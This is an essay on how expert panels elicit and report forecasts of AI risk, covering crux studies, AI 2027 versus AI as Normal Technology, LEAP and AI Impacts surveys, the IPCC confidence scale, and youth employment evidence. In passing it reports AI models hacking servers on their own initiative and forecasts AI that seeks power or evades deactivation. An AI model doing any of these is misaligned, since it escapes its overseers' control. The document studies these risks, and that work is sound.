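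| A general-purpose robotic system assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 5% | 20% | Narrows by 2.8% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | Narrows by 2.0% |
| The computing power needed to match the best AI results in a major field falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% | 15% | Narrows by 1.4% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | Narrows by 0.1% |
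| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that someone has solved alignment in theory | 5% | 5% | Widens by 2.0% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | Widens by 10.3% |

The METR question was clearly the best of these. It was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting a ten-minute version of the same question, and the next best was the most useful for only seven. The ranking below the top few is much less certain because the groups were small.

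In the median pair on the METR question, Rosenberg and colleagues call the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Probability that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Averaging the two possible gaps requires deciding how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues used 22.2%, a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%.

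0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The gap would therefore shrink by about one point. The study reports a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, to 21.48 points, apparently because it measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart, like the two experts in the example. They would move closer only if METR did not find them, because Yael would then worry less. The median sceptic would have reacted much more strongly than Blake to the discovery, moving from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening. Most of the expected convergence therefore depends on years passing without such a discovery.

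This also makes the best crux slow to resolve, since nobody can record a "no" before the deadline at the end of 2030. A "yes" could come earlier, but people may argue about whether it has. In the question about disabling a power-seeking system, hacking on the system's own initiative counts as power-seeking, so the models that entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 may well meet that condition. But the developer must also have tried to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, and someone would have to decide whether stopping a run while keeping the model qualifies as trying to disable it.

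The METR question has a similar weakness. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked what "evade deactivation" meant. It could mean that other copies of a system start up when someone switches one off, or that the system can break into secure computing clusters, which would be far harder.

Some popular topics of debate had very little effect on the estimates. Neither faster US growth nor a federal rule requiring developers to test AI systems before release would have changed the median in either group. People could expect such a rule to help and still take its adoption as a sign that AI had become more dangerous, so the result for the rule does not show that testing is useless.

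The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that possibility alone would push their current estimate above 0.1%. A small expected change therefore comes partly from being confident, and a panel should not take it as proof of a closed mind.

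Resolving several cruxes together might narrow the disagreement more than resolving the best one alone, but the study asked about each separately. Their effects would overlap if, for example, METR finding the dangerous abilities also made developers more likely to disable a system, as it probably would. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to arrange informative questions into simplified networks of probabilities, a better method for questions that depend on one another.

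### What the two groups expected after 2030

The groups agreed more about how powerful AI would become than about how soon it would become dangerous. The median participant in each group saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to improve slowly, and societies to hold back from using some powerful systems.

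At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
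| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns do not add up because each figure is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the groups disagree largely about timing. Timing is probably part of the explanation, but the survey changed the outcomes it asked about as well as the period. On whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the medians were still far apart, at 12% and 0.02%. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, so nobody knows whether a forecast for the year 3000 is informative.

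If timing is the main dispute, a study that ends in 2030 can settle only a little of it, because the sceptics expect no disaster by then and the concerned group places most of the risk later. Truong and colleagues also traced most disagreement about existential risk to forecasts and causal claims.

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about complex events usually fail. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed on whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

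The two outlooks lead to very different figures even when people reason in a similar way. A sceptic might think that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance once the previous ones have happened, which gives extinction a probability of about 0.1%. Someone on the other side might think that survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, which gives survival a probability of only 59%. A panel could ask each person to work through the other's list, which may show that one of them considers a step on the other's list unnecessary.

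For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would be far less worried if leading alignment researchers became less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their view at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated such a change of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. If so, an expert body needs evidence that both groups trust, and an announcement from one side's experts may have no effect on the other side.

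### Two forecasts that agree about the next few years

A later exercise brought together people who had published opposing accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

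In July 2025, some of the authors attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

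The statement lists 11 points on which the sides agree. They think AI will be at least as important as the internet and could outscore the best human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that current systems should not control anything critical. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and want governments to watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

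Both sides use "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. They expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until such systems exist, and they agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

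This difference comes largely from disagreement about causes. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers will still have to learn from using AI in the real world, which takes time. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side published by the AI Futures Project, also disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling systems without aligning them. Evidence could bear on all these points. The reply also objects to giving risks less priority because they are "speculative". Whether to do so is partly a question of inductive risk.

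If both theories predict much the same events until 2029, observing those events won't change anyone's mind. But the statement may exaggerate the agreement. People can agree that something is possible even if one gives it a 5% chance and another gives it 60%. Both sides say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* side agrees "only barely". The statement would have been more informative if each side had given its own probability.

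Kapoor and Narayanan are more specific than the other side about what would change their minds. They write that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. They would also consider their view to have failed if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. A contributor to the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan had also said he would change his assessment considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether this test was met without an agreed list of tasks and an acceptable failure rate.

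The statement gives no equivalent test for the *AI 2027* side. That side says that events since April 2025 and improvements to its model had moved its median dates back by two to four years. It also treats some tests of AI's ability to do research as important evidence. A fair test of its view would be whether AI research speeds up dramatically after AI has fully automated it. Partial automation would not separate the two sides, because both expect the remaining human work to slow everything down. The group plans to develop measures that could show earlier which account is right.

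The authors did not need to settle these questions before agreeing on audits or on keeping AI away from critical systems. Some sceptics in the 2023 study likewise called a 1% risk high, and one thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. If the drawbacks of acting are small enough, either estimate justifies it. A panel should therefore ask what each member would recommend at the other side's probability, since the answers may show that a ministry can act while the experts still disagree.

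### Whether people know what would move them

All these calculations rely on how people say they would react to something that has not happened. They may be wrong, or they may name a crux they consider almost impossible to look open-minded without risk of having to change their view.

The 2023 study contains good evidence for this objection. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if there were two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median estimate among concerned participants was 37%. In the longer version, where participants spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Those who gave lower figures may have expected such incidents to frighten governments into acting, but a panel could hardly base a research programme on either median.

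Concerned participants also often said that new policies would barely affect their estimates. Yet during the project, one of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and leading figures were taking the risk more seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues consider these results inconsistent, but they do not prove that anyone misreported, because a specific policy is different from a general change in public opinion.

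The best reply is that others can check a stated crux later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the study's code and data, lists each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. According to the forecasts listed under "Yael", her estimate should be about 19% if METR has not found the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. If she still says 30%, the organisers can ask her why.

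She might have a good answer, because many other things will have happened by then. The check works best when a crux resolves on a known day, so that a panel can ask for estimates just before and after the news. It works less well for the METR question, where the absence of a finding would gradually become less surprising over several years. A panel could start with cruxes that resolve within a few months and see how closely its members follow their own predictions, to learn how much to rely on what they say about 2030.

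## Stating how sure the experts are

When a panel reports its members' estimates as a single range, readers cannot tell whether every member was unsure or whether members were confident of different answers. A ministry needs to know which, because the right next step differs. If every member was unsure, better data may help. If members were confident of different answers, the panel should first look for the premises behind their disagreement.

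### Uncertainty and disagreement in the same range

Suppose three experts estimate what percentage of a country's companies will use AI agents in 2030. Their best estimates are 10, 20 and 60. Each has a standard deviation of 5 points, which means roughly that each sees a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies within 5 points of their estimate. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, and variances can be added:

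Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their best estimates

The average of the three estimates is 30, so the calculation is:

Experts' own uncertainty: 5² = 25

Disagreement: ((10 − 30)² + (20 − 30)² + (60 − 30)²) / 3 = 467

Total: 25 + 467 = 492

Disagreement makes up 95% of the total variance. Suppose instead that all three experts say 30, each with a standard deviation of about 22. The total variance is again about 492, but none of it comes from disagreement.

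A panel could summarise either group as "30%, give or take 22 points", but this would badly misrepresent the experts who disagree. A figure of 40% is well inside that range, yet all of them think it very unlikely, because it is four standard deviations from the nearest estimate. The experts who all say 30% consider 40% one of the more likely results.

Single events need a different calculation, because each expert gives one probability instead of a range. The variance for an expert who puts the chance at *p* is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. If three experts put the chance of an event at 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is 30% and the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Disagreement accounts for only 0.047 of this, or 22%, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty about whether the event will happen. But a minister might act differently at 10% than at 60%, so the panel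 should also print the individual estimates.

A published range can also combine each expert's own uncertainty with disagreement among experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Participants gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, machines had a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and the 20 years between those dates reflect both the uncertainty and the disagreement.

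Grace and colleagues also drew a confidence interval around the average, and it was narrower than in their 2022 survey. They warn that it narrowed because more people took part, which made the average more precise. The researchers' predictions had not converged, though a reader who saw only the narrower interval could easily think they had.

### Ways to collect the estimates

In *structured elicitation*, organisers use a fixed procedure to collect and combine experts' numerical judgements. One such procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts answer in repeated rounds. Neil Thompson, Peter Slattery and colleagues used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 types of risk anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of these more than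 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

The research team's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), adds that five risks stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The researchers warn against adding up the probabilities, because the categories overlap and one disaster could make another more likely.

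The definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. An expert could therefore put a risk at 15% because a very expensive cyberattack seems fairly likely, while thinking a million deaths extremely unlikely. A panel using this method should ask about deaths and financial losses separately.

IDM also reports that the experts spread their probabilities between moderate and catastrophic harm, and interprets this as doubt about how bad the harm would be. If the figures are averages for the whole group, confident experts who disagreed with each other could have produced the same pattern.

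The method's main advantage is anonymity. People can change their minds without embarrassment, and a famous professor has less influence over the others. It also works with hundreds of participants in different countries. However, some may move towards the group's answer simply because it is the group's, which would narrow the range of estimates although nobody had learned anything. Publishing the estimates from every round, along with the reasons people gave for changing them, would help readers judge whether this had happened.

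The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") puts more emphasis on discussion. Experts first study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss why they differ. After the discussion, they privately answer again, and the organisers combine these second answers, usually by averaging them.

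Experts use the discussion to share evidence and check whether they have understood the question in the same way, but they do not have to agree. Thinking about the limits of their range before their best guess may make them less overconfident. Because each expert gives a range, the protocol lets a panel separate uncertainty from disagreement. However, it takes more time than a questionnaire and needs a chair who can keep the discussion fair.

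Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that gives some experts more weight than others. The experts first estimate quantities that the organisers already know or will soon be able to check. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the organisers count how often they do. They also reward narrower ranges, because a forecast that unemployment will be between 0 and 100% is always right but useless. Experts who do well on both measures get more weight in the final estimate, and those who do badly may get none.

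Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions seems fairer than weighting them by reputation. The method still usually beats a simple average on questions that researchers did not use to set the weights, though by a smaller margin. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI. Researchers could ask economists to predict next month's employment figures, but no test question closely resembles the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, and someone good at predicting employment may have no special insight into that risk.

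The IDEA protocol seems the most practical method for a body the size of the UN Panel to use on a few important findings. The Panel's 40 members could answer privately and then discuss the questions on which they differed most. Giving some members' answers more weight than others' would be hard to defend, because the UN chose the members partly to represent different regions and fields.

### Two recent surveys

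In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published new results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the new questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

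The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. They gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which they thought only 80% likely. Multiplying the two medians gives:

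Chance of AGI by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the even-chance date is about 2057. This is approximate because the median for one question may come from a different expert than the median for the other.

Readers also have to notice that the question is about what the panel will say. An earlier LEAP survey asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. If experts expect 25% of the panel to choose "rapid", that doesn't necessarily mean they see a 25% chance of rapid progress. They could be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose it and that this quarter will be wrong. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the Institute for revising its text after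 readers pointed out the problem.

The AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 reached many more people but asked them earlier. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers collected the answers in December 2024. They wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. They analysed 1,580 replies after removing people they had invited by mistake.

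| | AI Impacts | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | December 2024 | April and May 2026 |
| Participants | Researchers who had published in six AI venues | A standing panel of AI experts |
| Milestone | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | A commercial system beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of labour |
| 50% date | 2042 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

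The difference between the dates does not show that experts have become more cautious since 2024. The AI Impacts milestone has the earlier date even though it is harder to reach, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The difference must come from something other than the difficulty of the milestones, such as who took part or how the organisers asked. Within the AI Impacts series, where the question stayed much the same, the date moved earlier, from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042.

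AI Impacts also asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some participants gave very high figures. Portfolio reports that across three versions of the question, 51% of participants put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

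The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in about a year, though opinion may have changed much less. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least 10%, depending on the question. People tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group raises its answers. The share of participants above a fixed level is a better measure of change.

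A survey that requires a number can also hide the view that no estimate is possible. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would destroy humanity, or permanently take away its control of the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others thought it was low. Another group replied that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. If they had been required to give a number, they might have written 50%, and readers would have thought they were alarmed when they meant that they didn't know.

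### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys show how strongly wording can affect forecasts. One question is about when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about technical feasibility, regardless of whether anyone adopts the technology.

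Experts expect machines to be able to do every task decades before they can do every occupation, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. In 2023, experts gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the survey published in 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years.

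Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why participants answered the question about all occupations differently from the question about tasks. They note that before answering the occupations question, participants considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable. This may have reminded them of obstacles that the word "tasks" did not bring to mind. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption.

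Forecasts also depend on which number participants are given. Some participants received a probability, such as 50%, and had to name the year. Others received a year and had to give the probability. In 2023, those who named a year expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

The effect can be far greater for very small risks. Grace and colleagues cite earlier research by Karger and colleagues in which members of the public estimated the existential risk from AI. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower figures when the question included examples of very unlikely events with their odds. AI researchers may be less easily influenced, but it would be unwise to assume they are immune.

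Definitions of AGI create a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that forecasts vary with the definition of AGI. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said such a system already exists. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising because the definition requires much less than LEAP's.

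The Institute's own post mixes up two definitions of AGI. A footnote defines it as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, but the main text requires only better work than a professional at the 90th percentile. A panel should print the exact question next to the result. If the answer is important, the panel should also give half the experts one version of the question and half another, and report the gap between their answers as part of the uncertainty.

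### Who answers

A survey can also mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. About one in ten of the researchers invited answered the latest AI Impacts survey, and about half of those who answered gave extinction or a similar disaster a chance of at least 10%. In principle, the share among all the researchers invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on what the others think. It is probably far from either extreme, but the replies alone cannot show that.

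The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that it might be biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent such bias by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. They found that most groups of researchers they compared had responded at similar rates. Only 10.3% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI that is smarter than people.

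These checks make a large bias less likely, but a smaller one is still possible because people with the same job and nationality can have different opinions. Participants who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If such people were more likely to reply, the average would be too high.

There may be a bias in the other direction. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the latest survey think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than before in the venues it covers. Those researchers know the newest systems best, but they also have a financial interest in AI, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would improve the estimates.

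The Delphi study has the opposite problem, since its participants specialised in assessing AI risks. People who think a risk is negligible are less likely to spend their careers on it. Selection is even stronger in video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers found people through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, as Palisade acknowledges. One of the 12 put the chance of extinction at about a half. His interview helps explain his reasons, but it does not show what his colleagues think.

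AI researchers can look much less worried when they are asked a different question. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. An expert body that quotes either figure without the question asked would give a false impression.

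### The climate panel's scale

Expert bodies also have to say how sure they are of findings that no survey has covered. The IPCC has a defined vocabulary for this. Its 2010 guidance to authors separates *confidence*, how well supported a finding is, from *likelihood*, the probability of an outcome.

Authors rate confidence by judging the evidence and the agreement. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement can be low, medium or high. Together these give one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest with robust evidence and high agreement, and lowest with limited evidence and low agreement. Between these extremes, authors have to use their judgement and explain it.

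If they have enough evidence to estimate a probability, they can add a likelihood term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A coin shows why the scale needs both parts. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. Someone who has never seen the coin might also say 50%, but with very low confidence. Ten heads in a row should change the second person's estimate but would hardly change the first's.

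Agreement needs careful interpretation, because people who rely on the same sources may agree without adding any evidence. Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question on extinction. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping text, which may well include reports of earlier surveys, so they should not be counted as 241 independent opinions and their agreement should not be rated as high. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when human experts have all read the same few papers.

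Readers do not always understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors meant. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50%. They tended to choose a figure well below 90% for "very likely" and well above 10% for "very unlikely". Their answers also varied with their political views and beliefs about climate change.

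In a later study, Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency in samples from 24 countries. In both studies, people understood the terms better when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (90–100%)". A table elsewhere in the report is less useful, because readers have to find it and remember it. An AI body can adopt this practice easily. It would also help translators, because words for degrees of probability don't match exactly across languages.

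Readers may take "low confidence" to mean that a danger is small, when it means only that the evidence is weak. This weakness of confidence ratings matters particularly for AI. The IPCC tells its authors to include findings with low or very low confidence only on subjects of major concern, and to explain why they are included. For an AI body, loss of control would surely be such a subject. A report limited to well-supported findings would leave out the dangers for which evidence comes late.

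### What "may" and "plausible" mean in the AI reports

Bengio and colleagues do not define a scale of confidence or likelihood when they describe how they wrote and reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The UN Panel does not define one in its description of its own report either. Both bodies use ordinary hedging words, whose meaning readers have to infer from context.

Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow by 2030, that it will continue at the same pace, and that it will accelerate dramatically. Only one of these can happen, so "plausible" cannot mean "more likely than not" in all three cases. It seems to mean that they do not rule out any of the three. A reader who sees only the sentence about acceleration could easily think that Bengio and colleagues expect it.

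They also write that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%. Here it may mean that, or only that the data are incomplete. They use "likely" for a present fact that nobody has measured well, whereas they used "plausible" for the future.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "may" even more broadly. It writes that AI-assisted screening of research papers "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Researchers can measure changes in workload, but the claim about catastrophes is a forecast for which the Panel gives no probability, so "may" could mean a 1% chance or a 70% chance.

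The Panel is clearer when it states a condition, as when it writes that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the present rate of improvement continues. Readers can then judge whether the rate will continue. Bengio writes in his foreword that the 2026 Safety Report draws on scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasts that give numbers and name their sources are easier to check than statements that something "may" happen.

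Either body could rate 10 or 20 main findings rather than every sentence, print the numbers wherever it uses a likelihood term, and use "may" only for outcomes it cannot rule out but has no basis for estimating.

### Rating the evidence on young workers' jobs

The effect of AI on young workers is a good test of the confidence scale because the findings appear to conflict. American estimates of the shortfall in exposed occupations were roughly 15%, and later 19%. Danish data show effects near zero, and Anthropic found slower hiring but no rise in unemployment.

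A panel rating the sentence "AI has reduced the employment of young workers" would probably write "medium evidence, low agreement" and give it low confidence. Economists can say quite a lot if the panel divides the sentence into narrower claims, but a minister who saw only the overall rating might conclude that they have nothing useful to say. The ratings below are illustrations, and a panel would have to examine each study's methods before adopting them.

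| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, compared with other occupations | Medium | High | Medium |
| AI caused most of that fall | Limited | Low | Low |
| In Denmark, AI had little effect on employment, hours or wages in the period studied | Medium | High | Medium |
| Firms have reacted by hiring fewer young people more than by dismissing staff | Limited | Medium | Low |

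Agreement on the American and Danish findings is high partly because few studies address each one. The same result from another source of data would justify more confidence. The rating for the cause is low because higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom or other factors could have reduced the hiring of young programmers at the same time. To raise the rating, a study would have to show that employment fell more where firms used AI more, after accounting for these factors.

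Much of the "low agreement" about the broad sentence may therefore come from comparing different countries. A panel that averaged a fall of 19% and an effect of zero would report a fall of 9.5%, which describes neither the United States nor Denmark. The variance calculation would count the gap between the results as disagreement, even if every economist accepted both.

The gap may also come from different measures. The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records to compare young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The best-known Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, and compares workers and workplaces that have adopted chatbots with those that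 have not.

Comparing workers who use chatbots with workers who don't could miss the effect that the American study found. If firms stop hiring beginners, the people they would have hired appear in neither group. Workers who already have jobs could keep the same hours and pay while graduates find it harder to get a first job.

To find out which explanation is right, a panel needs both measures for both countries.

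| If the results differ because of | Young Danes in exposed occupations, compared with other young Danes | American workers who use chatbots, compared with those who do not |
|---|---|---|
| The country | Little or no fall in employment | Clear losses in employment, hours or pay |
| The measure | A fall similar to the American one | Little or no effect |

The country and the measure could both matter, as they would if, for example, Denmark showed a fall of 5% on the American measure. Data on actual AI use in more countries would also help, because an occupation can be exposed to AI before many of its employers have adopted it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) draws on a survey of German firms about the AI applications they use, including text generators and customer service chatbots.

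Until those comparisons are available, a panel could publish this: "In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 15 to 19% relative to less exposed occupations (medium confidence). It is uncertain how much of this relative decline AI caused (low confidence). Danish data show effects near zero, but the studies use different measures, so the results do not yet show that the two countries differ." The panel should also state which months each dataset covers, so that readers who know only the earlier American figure can see how much the gap has grown.

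## Agreeing on a text and recording dissent

After drafting a sentence such as the one about young workers, a panel must decide whose agreement it needs before publishing it. A *consensus statement* is a text that a group of experts issues jointly, whatever degree of agreement the group's rules require. These rules vary so much that an expert named in two reports may have approved every sentence of one and only commented on a draft of the other.

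### What a name on a report means

The table compares the two AI bodies with the IPCC and with two other ways of agreeing on a text. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private non-profit organisations that advise the American government, often through committees that write "consensus studies". Open statements are short texts that organisers write and invite people to sign.

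| Text | Who decides the wording | What a name on it means | Where dissent appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The writing team, under the chair | The person wrote, advised or commented | On a page of the 2024 interim report; the 2025 and 2026 contents lists have no such page |
| UN Panel's Preliminary Report | The 40 members | Broad agreement, but not with every point | The contents list has no section for it |
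| IPCC summary for policymakers | Governments, line by line, with the scientists present | Governments accept each sentence; scientists confirm that it matches their chapters | In the document if it concerns science, in the record of the meeting if it concerns policy |
| National Academies consensus study | The committee | The member accepts the text, apart from any stated dissent | In a signed dissent inside the report |
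| Open statement | The organisers | Agreement with a few sentences | Nowhere, because people who disagree do not sign |

The *International AI Safety Report*'s writers can reject any comment, including one from a government's nominee. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the nominees provided "technical feedback only" and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. Citing the report as the shared opinion of more than 100 experts therefore overstates what those experts claimed.

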